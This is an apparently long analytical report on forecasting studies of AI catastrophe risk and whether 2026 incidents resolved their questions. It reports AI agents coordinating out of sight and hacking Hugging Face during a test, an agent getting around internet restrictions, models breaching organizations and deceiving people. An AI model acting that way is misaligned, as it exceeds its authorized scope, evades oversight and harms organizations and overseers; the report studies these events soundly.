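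The researchers may also have missed better questions. They and the participants came up with about 250 ideas, but the researchers collected forecasts on only a few dozen. The rest probably didn't include a much better question due by 2030. In the later conditional-tree interviews, no question for 2030 scored above 1.3 percent of the maximum with the concerned experts, although the screening may have thrown out good ones.

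In its summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, the Forecasting Research Institute argues that when people disagree a lot, probably no single question would help much, because if one existed "they would already disagree less". This doesn't follow logically. The forecasters at 1 and 40 percent disagree a great deal, and one question would settle nearly all of it. But for that to happen they would have to agree on what the event implies, and the real participants disagreed about that.

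If Blake adopted Yael's 31.5 percent chance of the ARC Evals finding but kept the same conditional estimates, Blake's overall estimate of catastrophe would rise from 0.200 to 0.204 percent. Doing the same with the group medians would take a skeptic from 0.1 to about 0.3 percent. The concerned participants' higher probability for the finding therefore accounts for almost none of the gap, which comes from disagreement over how much danger would remain after it.

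The two sides may also imagine different events when they read the same words, as Alex Lawsen suggested to the researchers. If the question says an AI "resists being shut down", a concerned forecaster may picture a system holding out against powerful governments, while a skeptic may picture one that meets the definition on a technicality. The two might react the same way if they saw the same event actually happen.

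The ARC Evals question can be read in weaker or stronger ways. "Evading deactivation" could mean that a program starts a new copy of itself when someone deletes the old one, or that it survives on secure computers it has broken into, which is much harder. The one skeptic who doubted the danger said the three abilities might exist only in a very weak form.

But the gap persists when the question defines the event precisely. Participants considered whether two of the United States, China, the European Union and Russia would be officially at war with each other for at least a year by 2030. If that happened, the concerned group's median estimate of long-run catastrophe would be 40 percent and the skeptics' would be 0.2 percent. The camps may disagree about AI incidents partly because they imagine different events, but they disagree nearly as much about the consequences of an event that everyone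 would recognize.

The researchers did not ask how participants would react if several of the events happened, so the study cannot show whether a combination would close the gap that no single event could.

### Whose change of mind would count?

For each group, the most informative question due by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds.

| Event by 2030 | Group | Chance | Estimate of catastrophe if it happens | If it does not | POM |
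|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster from the 2022 tournament reaches 5% or more | Skeptics | 5% | 1% | 0.02% | 1.15% |
| | Concerned | 30% | 28% | 16.7% | 0.43% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | Skeptics | 3% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0% |
| | Concerned | 20% | 6% | 32.4% | 2.43% |

All the figures are group medians, and the last column is again the percent of maximum. The five researchers were Paul Christiano, Neel Nanda, Richard Ngo, Rohin Shah and Nate Soares. The skeptics' second-best question, which also depended on superforecasters, was whether a panel of the most accurate ones would see at least a 90 percent chance of a technology capable of causing human extinction by 2100.

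The alignment researchers' views were the strongest divergent crux in the study. Seven of the nine skeptics who answered would not have changed their estimates if the researchers became less worried. Riley, who was at 30 percent, would have gone down to 15 percent if the researchers became less worried and up to 33.8 percent if they did not. The median pair for this question was Riley and a skeptic called Claire, who was at 0.0000001 percent and would not have moved. Both thought the researchers would probably not change their minds, so Riley would most likely grow more worried and the two would end up further apart. On the logarithmic scale, their disagreement would increase by about 10 percent on average.

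People might follow their peers out of loyalty or deference. They might also reason that if people they trust change their minds, surprising new evidence must have emerged. Rosenberg and colleagues think the second explanation is more likely but leave distinguishing the two to later work.

Some of the answers fit the second explanation better. The concerned group would have updated somewhat if superforecasters, who were not their peers, had changed their estimates. And if three of the five researchers had merely halved their estimates, the median concerned participant would have gone from 25 to 6 percent, while someone copying respected colleagues would more likely have stopped at half. The participants may have been thinking of an alignment breakthrough that would reassure several worried experts at once.

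The skeptics' indifference to alignment researchers looks more like distrust. One skeptic, called Gus, said that these researchers seem to think very differently and that an update would depend on why they had changed their minds, which is a reasonable view of evidence too. The two questions also involve changes of different sizes. The superforecasters' median would have to rise about thirteenfold from its 2022 level, while the alignment researchers' would only have to halve. A halving could not be very good news to someone already at 0.1 percent.

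A better test, which participants were not given, would also tell forecasters why their peers changed their minds. If peers matter only as a source of information, their change of mind should then add little. If it still moved people a lot, loyalty or deference would explain the effect better.

### Did the two sides understand each other?

The adversarial collaboration also tested the critics' claim that the 2022 tournament's gap arose because the two sides had not properly engaged with each other. Over the eight weeks, the median skeptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. Before the debate, the skeptics read Holden Karnofsky's "Most Important Century" essays and other material that Open Philanthropy staff had recommended. Most also attended question sessions with AI risk experts from DeepMind, the British government's research agency ARIA and Open Philanthropy.

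Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other camp, and the two tried to summarize each other's views before looking for cruxes. The researchers moderated about 35 of these calls. At the end, the researchers asked everyone for the best three arguments on each side and compared the lists, which mostly matched. Both groups, for example, gave the difficulty of killing everyone as a leading argument for lower risk and the difficulty of aligning AI as a leading argument for higher risk.

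The two lists mostly matched, but a reader of the institute's forum post pointed out that the skeptics' version omitted the first claim on the concerned group's list, that survival requires many things to go right. This claim is close to the center of the dispute. A concerned participant called Teshi explained that skeptics tend to list the steps that must all occur for humanity to go extinct, multiply their probabilities and get a small number, while concerned people do the same for survival and get a small probability of that instead. Skeptics may have missed the argument, or they may just have thought others more important, since the report cites only one concerned participant as putting it on the final list.

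The discussions barely moved the estimates. The skeptics' median went from 0.10 to 0.12 percent and the concerned group's from 25 to 20 percent. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six attributed the change to policy responses to AI. The project coincided with the weeks after the release of GPT-4, when governments and the public began to pay more attention. Only one participant cited something like a new argument, which was a better understanding of how often other species went extinct after humans arose.

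Small shifts are common in adversarial collaborations. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 percent of scholars who had taken part in one reported some change in their beliefs, 24 percent reported none, and about 41 percent said it was complicated.

Rosenberg and colleagues describe their evidence against the engagement explanation as "moderate" in their summary and "strong" in their conclusion. "Moderate" seems right. Restating an argument is a fairly low standard of understanding, and some participants still thought the other side had misunderstood them. Three of the 11 concerned participants were dissatisfied with the skeptics as a group, and one skeptic was dissatisfied with the concerned group. The concerned side also spent far less time on the project. But if a lack of contact had been the main cause of the gap, tens of hours of contact should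 have narrowed it more.

The project published a 17-page article in *Risk Analysis*, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025). Its title emphasizes the updating of beliefs, while the earlier report's title emphasized the roots of the disagreement. The subtitle now refers to the "limits" of adversarial collaboration instead of its "potential and pitfalls". Harrison Durland and Otto Kuusela joined as co-authors.

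Readers drew opposite lessons from the failure to persuade. One commenter on the forum post argued that if a long, complicated argument fails to move smart people with good forecasting records, it is probably not good enough to overcome the usual presumption against such arguments. Another had already argued that anyone predicting a break with the past has to explain why the future will differ, so the concerned side's case necessarily has more steps. The first argument depends on forecasting skill carrying over to the distant future, and the 2022 tournament's results so far give no evidence that it does.

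### Agreement about the next thousand years

The camps were closer on a broader question about a longer period. At a participant's suggestion, the researchers asked for the chance of at least one of three severe outcomes within a thousand years: extinction caused by AI, a fall of more than half in the human population, or average human well-being below 4 on a ten-point scale because of AI. The median was 40 percent for the concerned group and 30 percent for the skeptics. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* leads with the point that even some skeptics see a real chance of catastrophe on this timescale.

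| Median chance of a severe outcome from AI | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| Between 2100 and 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| Between 2200 and 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time before 3023 | 40% | 30% |

The skeptics' medians for the three periods add up to nearly 40 percent because medians for separate periods need not sum to the median for the whole span. For existential catastrophe by 2100, the concerned group's final median was about 170 times the skeptics'. For the broader list of outcomes with the same deadline, it was less than five times as high, but the gap grew from 20 to 27 percentage points. The gap fell to ten points only when the deadline moved to 3023.

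Both groups expected powerful AI this century. The median estimate of the chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95 percent of economically relevant domains by 2100 was 90 percent among skeptics and 88 percent among concerned participants. They disagreed about what would follow. The median date by which they expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the skeptics, and three of the 11 skeptics answered "never". Some participants did not think such a change would necessarily be bad.

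Skeptics gave several reasons for the long delay. Some important tasks might still need people after AI had mastered most of the others, as has happened with self-driving cars. Machines might take much longer to develop physical skills than cognitive ones, and without physical skills an AI would struggle to gain control of physical resources. People might also decide not to use powerful AI widely, or find it too expensive. The median skeptic gave a 20.4 percent chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 but not be widely deployed, compared with 4 percent for the median concerned participant.

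An incident in the 2020s would have to change a typical skeptic's beliefs about both how dangerous AI is and how soon the danger will arrive. One skeptic, James, said his view of the risk would be substantially different for the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century. Someone with that view could take an incident as a serious sign of trouble in 2250 and still barely change their estimate for 2100.

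## Have any of the incidents happened, and did forecasters move as they said they would?

By early October 2026, the deceptive-AI incident in the tree study had happened, if its question is read literally. It was debatable whether developers had shut down a power-seeking system, the subject of another question in the study. None of the other incidents forecasters were asked about had happened. There is no public sign that the Forecasting Research Institute, Metaculus or Manifold has ruled on any of these questions, or that anyone has asked the original participants whether they changed their estimates of catastrophe as they had said they would.

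### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, a large group of AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). METR investigated independently and reported the same month that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored.

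Other companies have disclosed similar incidents. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organizations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). It disclosed a fourth case in September. Meta and Google have also disclosed unauthorized access.

OpenAI then slowed its work several times. In August it announced a two-week pause in part of the training of its latest models, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 20 September an agent in a training run got around a restriction on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top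 AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, September 2026). A few days later Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, September 2026).

One of the tree study's interviewees had described something close to this in advance, proposing as an event for 2030 that ordinarily trained agents commonly take mildly power-seeking actions, such as giving deceptive answers or "messing with operators & reward functions". McCaslin and colleagues list this among the ideas that their question writers never finished wording, so nobody forecast its probability.

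### Has an AI system deceived its developers?

The deception question (ZD30) requires only that one of the top three labs publicly report deceptive behavior by one of its most advanced systems. OpenAI did this in September 2024, when it reported in the o1-preview system card that a monitor had flagged just under 1 percent of the model's answers as deceptive.

The forecasters must have had more than that in mind. In March 2023, four months before the survey, OpenAI had already described in its technical report on GPT-4 how the model told a worker hired online that it was a person with poor eyesight when it needed help with a CAPTCHA. If such reports counted, the event was close to certain, yet the superforecasters gave it a 32 percent chance and the experts 66. They may have missed the clause about lab reports, or relied on the study's summary, which mentions a costly incident.

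The July attack is closer to the interviewee's original idea, in which a deployed AI system does something bad or deceptive and a fault analysis concludes that "it wasn't a mistake". The agents were being tested, not deployed, but the final wording covers any system developed by a top lab. It also covers damage of at least $10,000 if a panel of experts concludes that the system was hiding its plans. The question writers deliberately set this figure low, noting that a non-fatal workplace injury costs a British employer about $14,000. Responding to a break-in by 700 agents almost certainly cost Hugging Face more than $10,000.

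The remaining issue is whether the agents hid anything. The forecasting question allows for passive concealment, and the agents used an unapproved board to coordinate an attack that OpenAI did not trace to them until a week after it ended. A panel could reasonably call that concealment, or it could decide that the agents never tried to hide the board and OpenAI just wasn't looking. Read literally, the clause about lab reports makes the answer yes in either case, but a forecaster who pictured real deception could say the event they forecast hasn't happened yet.

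### The questions that have not come true

The ARC Evals question requires METR or a similar project to conclude that leading models can plan their own replication, acquire resources and evade deactivation. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, would probably qualify as a similar project. It has reported that, in controlled tests, models are getting better at the separate skills needed for self-replication. But the question requires all three abilities in real-world conditions or a close simulation. METR's August findings cover how the agents behaved and worked together, not whether they could survive an attempt to shut them down.

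The attack is still relevant to how people might respond if the answer were yes. Rosenberg and colleagues list several reasons why some concerned participants expected such a finding to lower their estimates of catastrophe. One was that surviving the demonstration would show that people can contain dangerous systems during testing. The agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped while they were being tested.

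Participants in the adversarial collaboration also forecast whether, by 2030, a large model would provide a significant concrete example of power-seeking by demonstrating that it could deceive human experts over a sustained period. The July attack is at best a weak case, because a company that does not notice what its agents are doing has not necessarily been deceived by them. The researchers published answers from a typical member of each group, Zoe for the concerned and Blake for the skeptics. Both gave the event a 10 percent chance. If it happened, Zoe's estimate of catastrophe would have fallen from 21 to 18 percent and Blake's would have risen from 0.20 to 0.22 percent, so even a clear example would not have moved either of them far.

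Another question was whether an AI would, without being asked, write AI software that was better than itself at writing AI software, and deploy it without permission. Pascal, the typical concerned participant on this question, thought this 75 percent likely by 2030, and Ash, the typical skeptic, thought it 10 percent likely. No disclosed incident fits this description. Nothing like the two escalating disasters in the question on warning shots has happened either.

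The event in the lockout question (CX30) has not happened either. One of its conditions is that AI systems keep 1 percent of a country's people from much of their money for a year. For comparison, the question writers noted that British banks froze nearly 800,000 accounts in 2019 and 2020 over suspected financial crime, more than one for every hundred residents. Most of those people presumably got their money back within a year. But if banks hand such decisions to AI systems and appeals are slow, a country could cross the threshold without any dramatic event, and somebody would have to check banking statistics to find out.

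| Question | Deadline | Closest event so far | Status in early October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system deceives its developers | 2030 | Lab reports since 2023; July 2026 attack | Met on a literal reading |
| AI locks people out of money, votes, jobs or homes | 2030 | None | Not met |
| Evaluators find that models can replicate, gather resources and avoid shutdown | 2030 | Controlled tests of separate skills | Not met |
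| A model shows it can deceive experts for a sustained period | 2030 | July 2026 attack | Arguable, probably not met |
| AI writes and deploys better AI without permission | 2030 | None | Not met |
| Two AI-caused disasters, the second larger | 2030 | None | Not met |
| Developers disable or destroy a power-seeking system | 2050 | OpenAI's pauses | Arguable |

### Does a pause count as disabling a system?

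The shutdown question (ZA50) is the hardest to judge. It requires developers to try to "disable or destroy" one of their own systems, costing at least $5 million, after the system shows any of the listed power-seeking behaviors.

The cost condition is clearly met. The question writers cited an estimate that AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, cost $35 million to train in 2017, and today's leading models cost far more. The behavior fairly clearly qualifies too, since the list includes an AI system autonomously engaging in hacking. OpenAI had told the agents to hack, which could be an objection, but it had not told them to hack Hugging Face. Getting around the internet restriction in September would also count, because the list includes steps to circumvent developers' attempts to limit a system's activities.

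So the answer depends on OpenAI's response. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is the weakest candidate, because not releasing a model is different from making it unable to run. The model also strayed outside its authorized scope in internal tests, but that may not match any of the listed behaviors.

The September pause is a better candidate. The writers must have meant "disable" to cover something less than destruction, or they would not have needed both words. They set no minimum duration, an attempt is enough, and developers can act voluntarily. A model that can no longer use tools cannot hack anything or open a bank account, so in practice OpenAI disabled the abilities that the question is about.

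However, the pause may not count as a shutdown, because OpenAI described it as temporary and said it would resume training once it was confident that it had additional safeguards. The pause also applied to all of the company's most capable models, whether or not they had misbehaved, while the interviewee's original idea of "conflicts that cause you to shut down AI system" suggests a developer giving up on a particular system because of what it did. The public version on Metaculus specifies that the shutdown must be due to the behavior, but the study's wording requires only that the shutdown come after it.

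It is also unclear what "an AI system" means. If it means the running agents, OpenAI met the condition in July when it moved to contain them. But then any engineer who stops a misbehaving test of an expensive model would also meet it, and the event would happen many times a year. The superforecasters gave it a 38 percent chance by 2050 and the experts 54 percent, so they evidently had something rarer in mind. If the term means the underlying model, OpenAI would meet the condition only by taking that model out of use, and it has not announced doing so.

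The Forecasting Research Institute has judged one comparable case. In a 2026 survey, it asked when the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. On 12 June, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The institute decided that this did not count because the models were already public (*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026). That question was about initial release, so the decision doesn't settle what "disable" means in the shutdown question. But if the institute applied the shutdown question just as strictly, a temporary pause would probably not count.

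On balance, the event in the question does not seem to have happened yet. The training run that OpenAI stopped in September would count if the company abandoned the partly trained model because of what its agent did, since that would be a developer disabling a system after power-seeking behavior. If OpenAI restarts the run from a saved copy, it will have only paused the training.

### Two early changes of mind

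The superforecasters in the tree study are the only original participants known to have given a later estimate of the long-run risk. Seven of the eight did so in early 2024, when they rated combinations of events at least seven months after the main survey. Five had not changed their estimates of extinction by 2100. One had raised theirs from 0.1 to 0.4 percent and another from 1 to 4.2 percent.

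Both estimates rose about fourfold, more than the group's average multiple for deceptive AI (3.2) or for the shutdown of a power-seeking system (2.4). The rise was also far larger than a typical superforecaster expected from any event due by 2030. But none of the incidents on the study's list had clearly happened in those months, unless reports like the one about GPT-4 count, and that report came out before the first survey.

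McCaslin and colleagues suggest that recent events or the exercise of thinking through the scenarios may have caused the change. The second explanation is plausible because the researchers showed each forecaster the overall estimate implied by their answers for the sixteen combinations. A forecaster who saw that this estimate was several times their earlier figure could have revised the figure to correct a mistake, and that revision would not be evidence of how they respond to news.

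Either way, the rises were large enough to suggest that the estimates were much less stable than the conditional forecasts built on them would require. By the ceiling rule, a forecaster at 0.1 percent can give at most a 25 percent chance of reaching 0.4 percent by 2100, and the limit for going from 1 to 4.2 percent is about the same. Two forecasters in seven made rises of these sizes in less than one year. The two cases are hardly independent, though, because both forecasters had read the same news and done the same exercise.

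Three concerned participants in the adversarial collaboration lowered their estimates and attributed the change to the public response to GPT-4. Will Aldred predicted that warning shots would move estimates in this direction, but the release of GPT-4 was a product launch, not an incident.

### What the expert panel shows

The institute now has a much larger source of repeated forecasts, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which has regularly surveyed AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public since the summer of 2025. In the ninth survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, participants estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. This definition of catastrophe is very close to the 2022 tournament's. Participants gave separate estimates for two scenarios for 2030: slow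 progress, in which AI is only a capable assistant, and rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

| Median expert estimate of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts in 2022, from the tournament | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| LEAP experts in 2026, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts in 2026, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

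The experts of 2026 were no more worried about catastrophe this century than those of 2022, even if they assumed that AI would soon outperform people at nearly everything. This is odd, because AI had improved faster in those four years than the tournament's experts predicted. The most likely explanation is that the groups differ. The tournament's AI experts, whose answers Hadshar reported, included existential risk specialists, while LEAP draws on a broader range of researchers and industry figures. Comparing the two surveys therefore shows little about whether anyone's estimate changed.

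The LEAP experts' median for 2100 is five times as high in the rapid scenario as in the slow one, but neither figure is their overall estimate today. If an expert thought the two scenarios equally likely and ignored everything between them, their overall estimate would be 6 percent, and learning that progress was rapid would multiply it by 1.7.

Assuming rapid progress, the median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe from any cause at 15 percent by 2100. The median share attributed to AI was about two thirds, compared with 30 percent if progress was slow. Experts also expected more harm of less extreme kinds if progress was rapid. They forecast that Americans would report $70 billion in cybercrime losses in 2031 if progress was rapid and $46 billion if it was slow, up from nearly $21 billion in 2025. Something like the lockout could also come about politically, if democracies became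 authoritarian. Experts saw about a one-in-four chance that two of the eight large economies that are now democracies would do so by 2040 if progress was rapid, because they expected AI to strengthen surveillance and censorship.

### How much could an incident still surprise them?

LEAP's participants also estimated the chance of a smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert put the chance at 62 percent, the median superforecaster at 70 percent and the public at 35 percent. Both experts and superforecasters gave a 25 percent chance that such an event, if it happened, would come by 2031 and a 50 percent chance that it would come by 2035.

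These answers limit how far such an event could raise a forecaster's estimate of catastrophe. Under the ceiling rule, an event with a 62 percent chance of happening can multiply that estimate by at most 1.6. But the chance of the event by 2031 is only about 16 percent (62 percent times one quarter), so if it happened by then it could multiply the estimate by up to about six. The same disaster would therefore be much stronger evidence in 2028 than in 2048, because a forecaster who already expected it eventually would learn mostly from its early arrival.

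On Metaculus, forecasters had put a 75 percent chance on an AI malfunction causing 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage before 2032. The damage threshold in the LEAP question is a hundred times higher, which may explain some of the gap between the two forecasts. Even so, a disaster in the next few years could surprise LEAP's experts but would hardly surprise the Metaculus forecasters.

The kind of incident also matters. LEAP participants most often expected a harmful event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by military systems, so they already had attacks like July's in mind. Some also expected warning events to lead to protective rules before any catastrophe could kill a tenth of humanity, which gives them a reason to lower their estimates after an incident.

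The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict a release on safety grounds by 2030. Some forecasters who expected an early restriction took Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model as a sign that AI had reached dangerous capabilities. Others argued that governments have less reason to step in when companies hold models back voluntarily. By that reasoning, OpenAI's pauses could make strict regulation less likely, even though an incident prompted them.

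### A re-survey that worked, and its timing

The institute has already used the panel to measure how the same people change their forecasts. In the panel's first survey, in the summer of 2025, participants forecast how AI in 2040 would rate on a ten-point scale of technological importance, where level 8 is on a par with electricity and level 9 with agriculture. The institute repeated the question between 20 April and 11 May 2026, and 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results.

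| Average expected rating of AI in 2040 | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

The superforecasters moved about twice as far as the experts and closed half of the gap between the two groups. Individual participants moved in both directions, with 15 percent rising by more than one point and 11 percent falling by more than one. A technology can be impressive without being dangerous, so this result can't substitute for an estimate of catastrophe. Most experts and superforecasters in the survey expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. Still, the superforecasters moved toward the experts on a related question within nine months, whereas the two groups in the 2022 tournament never moved closer together on extinction.

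None of this measures forecasters' reaction to the 2026 incidents. The survey on catastrophe closed on 10 June, and the next one closed on 7 July, four days before the agents began their attack on Hugging Face. That later survey, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, was about benefits such as longer lives and higher incomes.

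In a separate survey, described in a 2025 memo on biological risks from AI, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3 percent. The estimate for 2028 rose to 1.5 percent if language models achieved certain test results in the first quarter of 2026. Most of the experts had doctorates, usually in biology or medicine, and skilled generalist forecasters gave similar answers. The institute thought the experts were underestimating what models could already do. If so, some of them may have treated a capability that models already had as a future possibility, and their current estimate should already have been near the higher figure. The quarter is now over, so the institute could check which results models achieved and ask the same experts for new estimates.

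### The public record

Metaculus' dated record might have shown whether forecasters moved after the July attack, but the last saved forecasts predate it. The one on extinction is from October 2025, and the one on how deadly an AI catastrophe would be is from June 2026. The first had already risen by one point and the second had fallen by 15, possibly because new people had joined. The site's full history should include later forecasts, but with so few forecasters, a change of a point or two would be hard to interpret.

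None of the original participants appears to have published a new estimate since the attack and compared it with the old one. The adversarial collaboration identifies its participants by pseudonyms such as Blake and Yael, and the tree study's researchers promised their interviewees confidentiality, so only the institute can match a person's estimate in 2026 with what the same person predicted in 2023.

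### What a proper test would measure

McCaslin and colleagues propose to re-survey participants as the questions resolve, beginning in 2030, and to check whether their new estimates of extinction risk resemble the ones they predicted they would give. A question can resolve "yes" before its deadline, so the institute could rule on the deception question now and re-survey participants while they are still easy to find and remember how they reasoned.

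Judges who do not know how the ruling would affect anyone's estimate should first decide whether an incident has happened. Otherwise a researcher could decide that the July attack was a "real" case of deception after seeing that it had changed people's estimates. Participants should also explain what kind of incident they had pictured in 2023. A forecaster who imagined an AI lying to its makers for months should not have to update because a monitor flagged some of o1-preview's answers.

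The test must compare each person's new estimate with that person's own prediction. One measure is the share of the predicted change that took place. Suppose an expert at 16.8 percent had said that the shutdown of a power-seeking system would raise their estimate to 23.5 percent. If the event happened and the expert's new estimate was 20 percent, about half of the predicted change would have occurred. Many superforecasters predicted no change, so the test for them is whether their estimates stay the same. With only eight people in the group, the average would again depend heavily on whether one of them reacted strongly.

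After an incident, a forecaster's estimate can reasonably differ from the one they predicted. A conditional forecast averages over everything else that might be true in a world where the incident happens. If the incident coincides with a breakthrough in making AI safe, a consistent forecaster may end up below the figure they gave. Adding participants would not remove this problem, because they would all have seen the same breakthrough. Removing it would take many incidents over several years. In the meantime, researchers could also ask forecasters what their estimate would be today if the incident had not happened. People may be bad at this hypothetical judgment, but it separates the effect of the incident from that of other news.

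The test also requires an estimate of how much forecasts vary when no incident occurs. The superforecasters' answers were fairly similar in two surveys two months apart, but some differed notably, and two of the forecasters later raised their estimates of extinction fourfold. Forecasters typically said they would raise their estimates from 0.25 to 0.3 percent, a change that would be hard to distinguish from this variation. Repeating the question several times in a period without incidents would show how much variation is normal.

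LEAP is better suited to this than the two original groups because it has hundreds of members and already has their estimates of catastrophe from just before the attack. The institute could give a random half of the panel a neutral summary of the July events, then ask everyone the June question again. The difference between the halves would show how much the incident changes the estimates of people who think about it carefully, at least for those who had not already followed the story. The institute could also ask participants why they changed their estimates, to learn whether those who lowered them were relying on a government response that had not yet happened.

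Such a survey would measure reactions, but it couldn't show whether the panel's members react as they predicted, because they have not said in advance how they would react. To test that, the institute would have to collect new conditional forecasts before the next incident. Its published accuracy study does not help, because the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 were about events, not about how people changed their minds. McCaslin and colleagues note that there is little experimental evidence about how best to elicit conditional forecasts, and that many of their own forecasters struggled at first to give coherent ones. The institute has also run a conditional-tree experiment on baseball games, where the answers arrive within hours. Baseball is unrelated to extinction, but the games can be used to test whether people change their estimates as much as they said they would.
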